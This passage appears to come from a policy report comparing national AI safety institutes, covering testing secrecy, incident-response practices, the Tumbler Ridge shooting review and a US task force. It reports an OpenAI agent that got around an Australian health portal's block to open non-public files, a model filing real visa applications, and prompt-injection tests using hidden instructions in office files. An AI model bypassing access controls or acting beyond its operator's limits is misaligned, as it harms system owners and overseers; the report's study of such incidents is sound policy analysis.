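About a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The story, which ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies in private.

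The same people said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of the new testing agreements. Some of them saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence over testing. Others in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt directly but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

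The account of the instruction depends on the Journal's sources, but a national-security memorandum that Trump issued the same week as the order is consistent with it. The memorandum's section on AI threats names security officials but leaves out CAISI. Cairncross's wishes would not have mattered if Commerce had been free to decide what its own institute published.

OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more money and responsibility, even though the institute tests its models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow down new models, whoever ran it. Nobody in the Journal's account argued for more attention to consumers. The dispute was over who would do security evaluation, and it affected the public because the agencies that won seldom publish.

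CAISI had also just lost a director. In April the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after four days in the job. Tom's Hardware, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the post. Chris Fall succeeded him.

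The dismissal shows that a White House quarrel with one company was enough to remove the head of the institute that tests that company's models. Other candidates from AI developers will have noticed this vulnerability. The dismissal had little to do with the choice between security evaluation and public-safety work.

### What the institute published afterwards

Publication resumed within weeks, starting with Chinese models.

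| Date in 2026 | Publication | American models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Named, for comparison |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute | Included without names |
| 16 October | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance, so no test results |

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July and released a summary nine days later (CAISI, 2026). One test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Three American models scored higher: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (38.1%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview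 (57.2%).

The report also includes tests that CAISI ran as a security evaluation but whose results could help anyone thinking of letting an AI assistant read their email. CAISI gave models a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid instructions in these files meant to trick the model into working for an attacker. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI's own software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. For these tests, CAISI kept the American models' safeguards on, as they are for the public.

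The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out six days later. Its text no longer names the American models and instead compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as a group. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American group reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

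Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the unnamed American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in the earlier report. The tests were not identical, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24%, but a difference in method of that size would not explain the gap between 57.2% and 76.2%. So the public learned that some American models had become much better at building attacks, but not which ones. The models may have gone unnamed for an ordinary reason, such as a condition the developers set or a preference of the British side.

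CAISI does not appear to have published a separate report on an American model since June. In late November, the latest news on its website was still about GLM-5.2, next to a research post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

The halt is probably not the main reason, however, because such reports were already rare. NIST's list of the institute's publications up to early June 2026 includes two pre-deployment tests with the British institute from around the end of 2024. It identifies two model evaluations after the June 2025 renaming, both of DeepSeek's models. Yet by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The NSA's arrival made permanent secrecy more likely, but the civilian institute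 had never published much about American models.

### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October the institute, now CAISSI, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers. The practices concern control incidents, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines as cases where an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system. Examples include an unauthorised payment, contact with outsiders or the movement of physical machinery.

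Under the practices, a developer should prepare for testing an agent by restricting its internet access to an approved list, building a way to shut it down quickly and assuming that it will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. During a test, the developer should watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring itself works. After an incident, it should preserve the evidence and confirm that the containment holds before restarting the agent. The agencies have in mind events like AISI's July hacking exercise, in which agents targeted a public software project.

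The voluntary SI incident practices are the closest thing to public-safety work that the American institute published in 2026. The people at risk are often bystanders, and developers should contact those affected. At the reporting stage, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers also share information with CAISSI and the NSA and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible. The government has promised less openness about its own reviews than it asks of companies about their accidents.

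The definition leaves out many harms, though. If an attacker tricks an agent into emptying someone's bank account, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, so this is not primarily a control incident. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions has probably not broken any limit its operator set. The practices are also written mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents, and secondarily for businesses that use them.

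Other staff at NIST may fill part of that gap. In November the agency published a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers harm from misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its main guide to handling incidents. The first part would cover cybersecurity, and the second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The second part is only an option so far, and NIST could drop it without changing anyone's mandate.

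### Money, staff and the routes of change

CAISSI has a 2026 budget of about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's, and no publicly known team working on harm to users. The Wall Street Journal cited experts who consider it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

Other agencies lend CAISI expertise, and their interests are in security. By May 2026 the TRAINS taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies, whose evaluators can take part in CAISI's tests. The 2024 announcement of the taskforce mentioned public safety alongside national security, but the May 2026 announcement described its members as experts "focused on AI national security concerns". Outside organisations can contribute through NIST's consortium, one of whose groups commented on the October practices. That group works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, so it is also poorly suited to discussing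 teenagers' use of chatbots.

Security takes priority at CAISSI on three of the four indicators: its written scope, its published work and, above all, control. The evidence on the fourth, money and staff, is thin but suggests the same.

The US changes came about differently from the British ones. In June 2025 Lutnick rewrote the mandate and dropped public-safety work, which the institute had hardly done. In June 2026 the president moved security evaluation work to other bodies. Crowding-out theory does not explain this move, because it predicts that the work with the most political pressure behind it will grow inside the institute. Here the pressure became so strong that more powerful agencies wanted the work for themselves. No public record shows how CAISI's staff divided their time, so effort may also have shifted within the institute.

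### Should the results be secret?

The government has sound reasons to keep the tests and their results secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers can also train a model to score just below the threshold of a published test. If a test uncovers a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before a patch exists would help criminals. Developers who voluntarily hand over unreleased models may stop if the results become public.

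There is also an argument for treating Chinese and American models differently. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so a report on it gives an attacker little new information, while a report on an unreleased American model would describe something foreign governments cannot examine. The argument is incomplete, because the administration let CAISI publish a July report with scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public.

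Critics of the order mostly accept that some details must stay secret, but they object to how much else is kept secret. Hickok points out that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not see the findings. SheKtaké notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives congressional auditors no role. Drug approval and vehicle safety, by contrast, involve some mix of published criteria and records that outsiders can eventually review.

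De Mooy offers a precedent from national security. For decades, American export rules publicly stated the key length, in bits, above which controls applied to an encryption product. Companies could therefore tell which products were controlled, even though the government's methods of assessing them stayed classified. For AI, De Mooy proposes that the government classify only the technical findings and publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and a prompt notice whenever it restricts a model.

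This seems the better position, and CAISI's practice supports it. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI published scores on private tests but withheld the test material, including the sensitive biology questions. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes another NIST programme, launched in July, that also grades models on data unavailable elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret provides most of the intended protection against cheating and attackers. Also hiding the fact that a review took place adds very little security, and it prevents anyone from checking whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

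How much a hospital or a small firm loses depends on what it needs. If the Treasury's clearinghouse works, the order serves a rural hospital reasonably well, because the hospital can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw. But a clinic deciding whether to let an AI agent read patients' emails needs to know how easily an outsider could hijack that agent. CAISI measured this for several models in July, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish the same result for the next model.

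## Canada and Australia: consumer and public incidents without legal powers

In Britain and the United States, ministers and officials narrowed what the institutes could study or moved decisions elsewhere. In Canada, a minister instead widened the institute's work in March 2026 by asking it to look into OpenAI's safeguards after a mass shooting by a ChatGPT user. The institute had no legal power to investigate this public-safety case.

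### A research institute with a public-safety agenda

The Canadian government created the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. According to its website, the institute aims to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced systems. The site lists risks from synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, and from systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. Fraud and impersonation harm ordinary people, so the institute's written scope includes public-safety work. Unlike the American institute's duties, that scope doesn't single out cyberattacks or weapons.

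Canada's industry ministry hosts the country's AI safety institute and runs its policy office. Two partners manage most of the research, according to the ministerial briefing *Question Period Note* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2025). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds outside experts, who propose their own questions. The National Research Council, the government's research agency, carries out projects the government chooses. It had started 13 by the time of the briefing, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous agents.

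Several of the CIFAR projects concern harm to the public. Ten grants announced in June 2025 covered subjects including misinformation. Two larger projects followed in November, one on AI-generated content that enters the justice system and the other on how AI models treat speakers of minority dialects. Canada was therefore funding research on bias nine months after British ministers told AISI not to focus on it.

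None of this work resembles an investigation into one company's decisions, which requires staff who can start at once and access to the company's records. An academic grant can take years to produce a result, and the researcher picks the question. The institute had some experience with developers through joint tests with other countries and an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to work together on research and testing, though Cohere had agreed to cooperate before anything went wrong.

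### From the banned account to the minister's request

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. After human reviewers examined the account, OpenAI banned the user but did not alert the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. About a dozen employees debated the case and some urged the company to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*.

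On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account the shooter had opened, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed, and gave that account to the police.

Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised in a letter that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, better detect users who return after a ban, and help distressed users find local services. OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June.

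On 4 March Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then announced a role for the Canadian institute. Reports differ on the role. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) describes a request to examine the company's model and advise the minister's office. BetaKit reported in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* that the institute would examine a report OpenAI was to write about its new systems for identifying dangerous users. The Logic described the task as assessing OpenAI's new safety protocols.

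Testing the model would not show how the company's protocols work. To examine the protocols, the institute's staff would need to know who reviews a flagged conversation, what the reviewer sees and how often reviewers call the police. If they have only the company's own report, they can check whether it is plausible but not whether the company's employees follow the protocols it describes.

### What happened to the review

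On 10 April, Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he said, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

Twenty days later he described less progress. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* quotes him as saying the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", in talks that included sensitive information about algorithms. He said the process was probably a little beyond negotiation and well under way. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI had shared its written rules by 10 April but not how its detection software works. Even so, the minister had announced full access before the institute and OpenAI had agreed on what the institute would receive.

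The institute does not appear to have published a report since then. In July its website had one blog post, on what information evaluators should share about their tests, and nothing about OpenAI. When Solomon defended the government's record on AI risk in September, he pointed to the institute and its new funding, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The institute may have advised him privately, since he originally asked for advice to his own office.

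The first public account of the shooter's conversations came in late September, when the American magazine Mother Jones published a report by Mark Follman, a journalist who had reviewed large parts of the chat history. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, writes that Follman found ChatGPT sometimes refused to discuss violence with the shooter but at other times took part in conversations about attacks. Follman could not find out whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account.

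The government said the story raised "serious questions". That would be a strange reaction if the institute had already given ministers a full account of the chats, although a government may also avoid discussing evidence during a police investigation.

It is hard to identify anything that changed because of the review. OpenAI made its main commitments in February, before Solomon involved the institute. He said in March that Altman had also agreed to recheck old cases under the new criteria, but OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit.

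### What the institute lacked

The institute could not order OpenAI to hand over documents. As of early March, OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the Canadian government, and the terms for sharing anything else were still under discussion eight weeks later. OpenAI gave the second account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) for a criminal investigation, which doesn't entitle a research institute to see it.

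Even with better access, the institute would have had no agreed standard for judging what it found. OpenAI had set its own threshold for calling the police and then changed it. In a hypothetical case, a company's software flags 10,000 accounts in a year, and 10 of them belong to people who will attack someone. A strict threshold sends 100 accounts to the police, including 3 of the 10. A looser one sends 2,000, including 8. The looser threshold identifies five more attackers but also gives the police the private conversations of 1,895 more harmless people.

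With access to the company's records, an institute could estimate such numbers. The choice between the two thresholds is political, and Canadians disagree about it. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a low mandatory threshold could damage privacy, and compared it to having Google monitor and report on emails. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots differ from email because companies design them to be agreeable and persuasive.

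The institute was also better suited to examining the model's behaviour than the human decisions in the case. In April Marc Miller, the culture minister, called the failure to alert the police "fundamentally a human error", because the software had flagged the account and people had decided not to act. No test of the model would have revealed that error. Follman's later account suggests that the model's behaviour mattered too, and the institute could test that by holding long conversations with the public version of ChatGPT and measuring how often it goes along with talk of violence.

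Finally, the arrangement did not require the institute to publish its conclusions. The institute could describe the kind of access it had, and say whether the new referral rules would have caught the June 2025 account, without revealing OpenAI's detection methods. The public still has to rely on OpenAI's own statements for the second point.

A voluntary review can still be a reasonable first step because it needs no new law and a company may be more open with technical staff who cannot fine it. Solomon argued that "hard cases make bad laws" and that the government had to see OpenAI's information before regulating. This argument would have been more convincing if the review had led to a public finding, but the government introduced a law six weeks later without saying what the institute had learned.

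### New money for research, new powers for a regulator

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 4 June 2026, promised the institute another $50 million for tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". The department's briefing four days later, *Question Period Note* (2026), calls the last item "transparency evaluations". This may be a slip, but the meanings differ. Outsiders can see the methods and results of a transparent evaluation, while a transparency evaluation could be a private study of how open a developer is.

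The money doubles what the government has committed to the institute since 2024. The strategy gives no period for spending it, so the annual increase is unknown. CFJC Today described the whole document as light on timelines and details. Even if the government spent all of the money in two years, the institute would have a much smaller annual budget than AISI.

Alongside this spending, the strategy includes work on cyberattacks and national-security threats, but it does not assign that work to the institute. It also promises a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. Neither the new funding nor its stated purposes would have helped the institute obtain OpenAI's records.

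Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would give those powers to a different body, a new independent Digital Safety Commission. Miller introduced the bill on 10 June. The government had not yet decided at the end of April whether the law would cover chatbots, but the bill covers those that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship with a user. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, a service would also need to have enough users to pass a threshold or be the subject of a specific government order. The bill would probably cover ChatGPT.

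The table compares the institute's position in the OpenAI review with the commission's position under *Bill C-34* as introduced (House of Commons of Canada, 2026).

| | Canadian institute | Proposed Digital Safety Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | What OpenAI agrees to share | Inspectors can require information or access |
| Standard | None in law | Duties to reduce the risk of harmful content and to intervene in crises, with details left to regulations |
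| Reporting | Advice to the minister's office | Annual report, with further reports possible |
| Penalties | None | Up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and more for offences |

The bill would partly supply the missing standard. It would require chatbot companies to disclose their thresholds for reporting a user who intends to harm themselves or someone else, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). Disclosure alone would let a company keep a high threshold, but regulations could set a stricter rule. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depends on such details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

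The commission would still need people who can test chatbots. The bill's table of contents lists provisions for consulting the telecommunications regulator, the privacy commissioner and the RCMP, but none for consulting the institute. A more general provision on agreements might allow the commission and the institute to work together. Without an agreement, the commission's inspectors may not know how to test a model, and the institute's testers, who work in a different ministry, cannot demand records.

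### The Australian institute and the health portal

The Australian AI Safety Institute has also faced a public incident, though a much less serious one. Its May 2026 agreement with the British institute commits the two to sharing information about what advanced AI can do, studying emerging risks and developing good practice for testing. It also allows them to exchange staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* names only one specific danger, cyberattacks, and also mentions how AI can strengthen defences against them.

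The following month, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal blocked the agent's request for information, and the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public.

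OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. According to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 23 September and said there was no sign of a wider break-in, but complained that OpenAI had not told the government until 10 September. OpenAI had known since August, and it sent its first notice to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

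Services Australia passed the matter to the cybersecurity centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and the government set up a task force. Neither BOL News nor Outlook India describes a role for the AI Safety Institute. The institute may have advised in private, but the signals directorate was the obvious choice to lead because it already investigates intrusions into government networks.

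A forensic investigation can establish which files the agent opened. But nobody told the agent to break in, so the model must be tested to find out how often the agent would do the same on another website and whether OpenAI's correction works. The Australian institute could run those tests if OpenAI gave it access.

An institute could also help before any investigation begins, because it deals with developers regularly and would be a better contact for warnings than a general inbox. It can receive warnings without legal powers, but making a company send one promptly requires them. Canada's chatbot bill would not help here because it covers services available to the public, and this agent was still in training.

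### Can a public incident change an institute's priorities?

The Canadian case shows that an incident can quickly change what a minister asks of an institute. Solomon made his request 22 days after the shooting, without altering the mandate. The two-task model would treat this as a rise in the reward for public-safety work. But the model assumes that an institute can do as much of either task as it chooses, and the Canadian institute could do only as much as OpenAI allowed.

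Voluntary access probably works worst after someone has been hurt. A developer that cooperates before a release learns about weaknesses it can still fix, but cooperating after a death may produce evidence against it. A lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge families said the families would probably seek US$1 billion from OpenAI. The company still had reasons to cooperate, including its reputation and the threat of regulation, but its lawyers would have had good reason to limit what it shared.

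In all three countries, strong enough pressure also brought in more powerful bodies. The NSA took over key decisions about American testing, Australia's signals directorate investigated the health portal, and the Canadian government proposed a commission to oversee chatbots. Public incidents can therefore lead a government to do more public-safety work without its AI safety institute doing much more of it. Of these bodies, only the Canadian commission would exist mainly to protect users.

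The extra $50 million does not clearly show that the shooting strengthened the institute. The timing fits, but the strategy does not link the money to Tumbler Ridge, and its stated uses are close to what the institute was already doing. The government also had other reasons to spend on AI safety research. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, a non-profit led by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to develop a safer kind of AI.

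A published study of how chatbots respond to users who talk about violence over weeks or months would be better evidence that the institute's priorities had changed. The institute could pay for the study with its new funding and start without OpenAI's records, because the company's chatbot is publicly available.

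## Placing one institute under several ministries

In Britain, the United States and Canada, a single minister or a small group of officials could change what an institute worked on. Joint steering, in which several ministries with different interests oversee one institute, makes this harder. If the security and consumer ministries must both approve an institute's work plan, neither can drop the other's subjects alone. Under such a rule, Peter Kyle could not have removed bias from AISI's list of subjects through a press release from one department.

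How much protection shared oversight gives depends on how the steering body works. Each subject needs a member responsible for it, because the other members have little reason to defend it. Whoever drafts the work plan decides which projects the members discuss. Ministries have to agree on how to spend a common fund, but if they pay separately, each can buy the work it wants.

The ministries also need a way to settle disputes. A unanimity rule protects existing work but lets any ministry block new work. Under majority voting, three security ministries can outvote one consumer ministry. If the prime minister decides, the politically weaker purpose is protected only while the prime minister cares about it.

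### Why the ministries need a single plan

Adding a second ministry can weaken an institute's incentives. In the two-task model, the best reward for a task was B / (1 + r·σ²), which assumed that one minister set it. In the 1990s the economist Avinash Dixit worked out what happens when several principals reward the same agent without coordinating. With n of them, the total reward falls to

B / (1 + n·r·σ²)

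The reward falls because each ministry cares only about its own subject. The security ministry gains nothing when a study of chatbot users succeeds, but it can cheaply win the institute's goodwill by making up for the loss when such a study fails, for example by protecting the institute's budget. This offsets part of the incentive the consumer ministry offers. The table uses the same invented values as before, with B and r both set to 1.

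| Task | Reward from one minister | Total reward from two uncoordinated ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests (error variance 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Studies of harm to users (error variance 4) | 0.20 | 0.11 |

When the ministries reward the institute separately, the reward for hacking tests falls by 8% and the reward for studying users, which is harder to measure, falls by 44%. The loss disappears if the ministries agree on one plan and reward the institute jointly. Joint steering therefore helps public-safety work only if the ministries actually decide together.

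### France: security and industry

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Two bodies lead it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. France 2030, a state investment programme, supports the institute. According to LNE (2025), the work falls to four existing organisations:

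- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses online platforms for regulators
- LNE itself, the national measurement and testing laboratory

This arrangement let France start quickly with experienced people. LNE alone had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software and robots. That experience is useful for public-safety work because one of INESIA's three missions is to evaluate reliability and performance, and an unreliable product can hurt people even when no one attacks it.

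INESIA's two leads, however, represent security and industry. The enterprise directorate exists mainly to help French companies, and a different directorate of the economy ministry handles consumer protection. Neither lead is mainly responsible for protecting the distressed teenager. Carrigan's evidence about agencies that both support and restrain the same companies suggests that this pairing could even discourage awkward findings about French products.

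INESIA's founding aims don't commit it to either security testing or public-safety work. At the launch, Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, said the institute would help people "use AI in confidence", as Indiplomacy reported. The government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) likewise presents INESIA as a way to create trust. That aim covers both purposes, since a bank worried about hackers and a parent worried about a chatbot both want to trust AI.

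The members are also unequal. ANSSI is part of the defence secretariat (SGDSN), one of the two leads, and had 696 staff according to the secretariat's annual report, *Rapport d'activité 2024*. PEReN is far smaller. If the leads disagreed, the dispute would presumably go to the prime minister, to whom the defence secretariat already reports directly.

ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), published the month after the launch, illustrates how a large member can interpret a vague aim. Its title means "developing trust in AI", and it approaches that aim by analysing cyber risks. INESIA's other three members contributed, as did the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. Foreign partners, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, signed the English version. Because this was ANSSI's project and not INESIA's, it is weak evidence of the institute's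 own priorities. But it shows that INESIA's members can publish joint work under one member's name, which makes published work harder to use as an indicator in France than in Britain.

French testers also took part in the 2025 joint exercise on AI agents.

### Japan: a technical host and a council of ministries

Japan involves more ministries. When it opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, it put the staff in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a technical body that the economy ministry oversees. The institute coordinates with a council of ministries and agencies, including those responsible for defence, police, communications and education.

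The institute's early publications covered both security and public safety. In September 2024 it released a guide to evaluating AI safety with ten criteria, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. A companion guide explained how to test a system by attacking it. Both guides are meant for companies that build or use AI, so they show the institute's scope more clearly than how it divides its own testing. Japan, like France, joined the 2025 exercise on agents.

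A large council can probably add subjects to a list more easily than it can rank them. The defence ministry loses nothing when a guide adds fairness, but it does lose if engineers are moved from cyberattack testing to fairness work. Someone still has to decide how to divide staff and computers among the subjects, and the host agency and the ministry above it are best placed to do so.

### The Super Intelligence Force

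President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the American version of joint steering, on 4 October 2026. It is a temporary task force that coordinates policy across the government, not a testing institute. Reviews of new models under Executive Order 14409 continue separately, and the Commerce Department manages them, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among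 the other members.

Clayton became intelligence chief in July after a career as a Wall Street lawyer and head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He has cited the way financial regulators manage risk as a model for AI, so he may favour audits and disclosure more than secret testing. But he said his priority was for America to stay ahead, because "the risk of not being first is high".

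### What the consumer-protection seat is worth

Ferguson's seat could help consumers. He can learn about an incident early and object to a recommendation before it reaches the president. If the Force designs a form for companies to report accidents, he can ask that it include a question about harm to users. He can also act outside the Force, since the FTC has its own legal powers and doesn't need Clayton's permission to open a case.

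None of the reported rules gives him a veto, though, and he cannot set the agenda. If an incident report reaches the government through defence or intelligence officials and they classify it, the FTC may also be unable to use it in a public case or warn the people affected.

The seat's value also depends on who holds it. In April 2026 Ferguson told senators that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). But in May 2025 he had asked for more staff and equipment to deal with AI fraud and intimate images posted without consent, according to Mondaq's *FTC Chair Ferguson Tells Congress Agency Needs Extra Resources*. So he will probably speak up about scams, but he is less likely to propose broad new duties for chatbot companies.

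Ferguson also has limited independence. Trump fired two of the FTC's Democratic commissioners, and by April 2026 only Ferguson and one other Republican remained on the five-member commission. Ferguson said the White House had not tried to influence his cases, but he also accepted that a president could dismiss him. If he had a dispute with Clayton, he would have to argue his side to the president, who can remove both of them.

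### What the Force has done since October

The Force's first test came when Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of the form, which had failed to load. None of the applications went through. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

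On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last could include harm to users, but the list does not require the advisers to study it.

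The leaders then divided some of the work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the companies' safety commitments. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the members discussed in November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences.

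So far the reported work has mostly concerned security and models that escape control. The charter covers more topics, including civil liberties, and Trump said the Force would consult consumers and public interest groups, so the final report could give ordinary users more attention than the meetings have.

### The accord and its deadlines

The commitments that Clayton's group oversees come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and has four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the whole system, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

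On 3 December the Force met the companies and set dates for these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
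| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance |

The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have only the company's own rules to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits.

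The accord also leans towards security. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems among the areas that controls should cover. A company could have controls in all four areas without measuring whether its chatbot makes users' distress worse, and its auditor would not have to check. If Ferguson wants to use his seat to help consumers, the January standards are an obvious place to start, because the companies have not yet settled them.

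Even voluntary audits may have some legal force. Kupor and other officials believe that reports to a company's board have serious consequences under securities law, since directors who ignore a warning could face claims from investors. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor also said the government should be able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. But securities law mainly protects shareholders, who may not care much about a harm that costs the company little, even if it badly affects a few hundred users.

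### Equal seats, unequal resources

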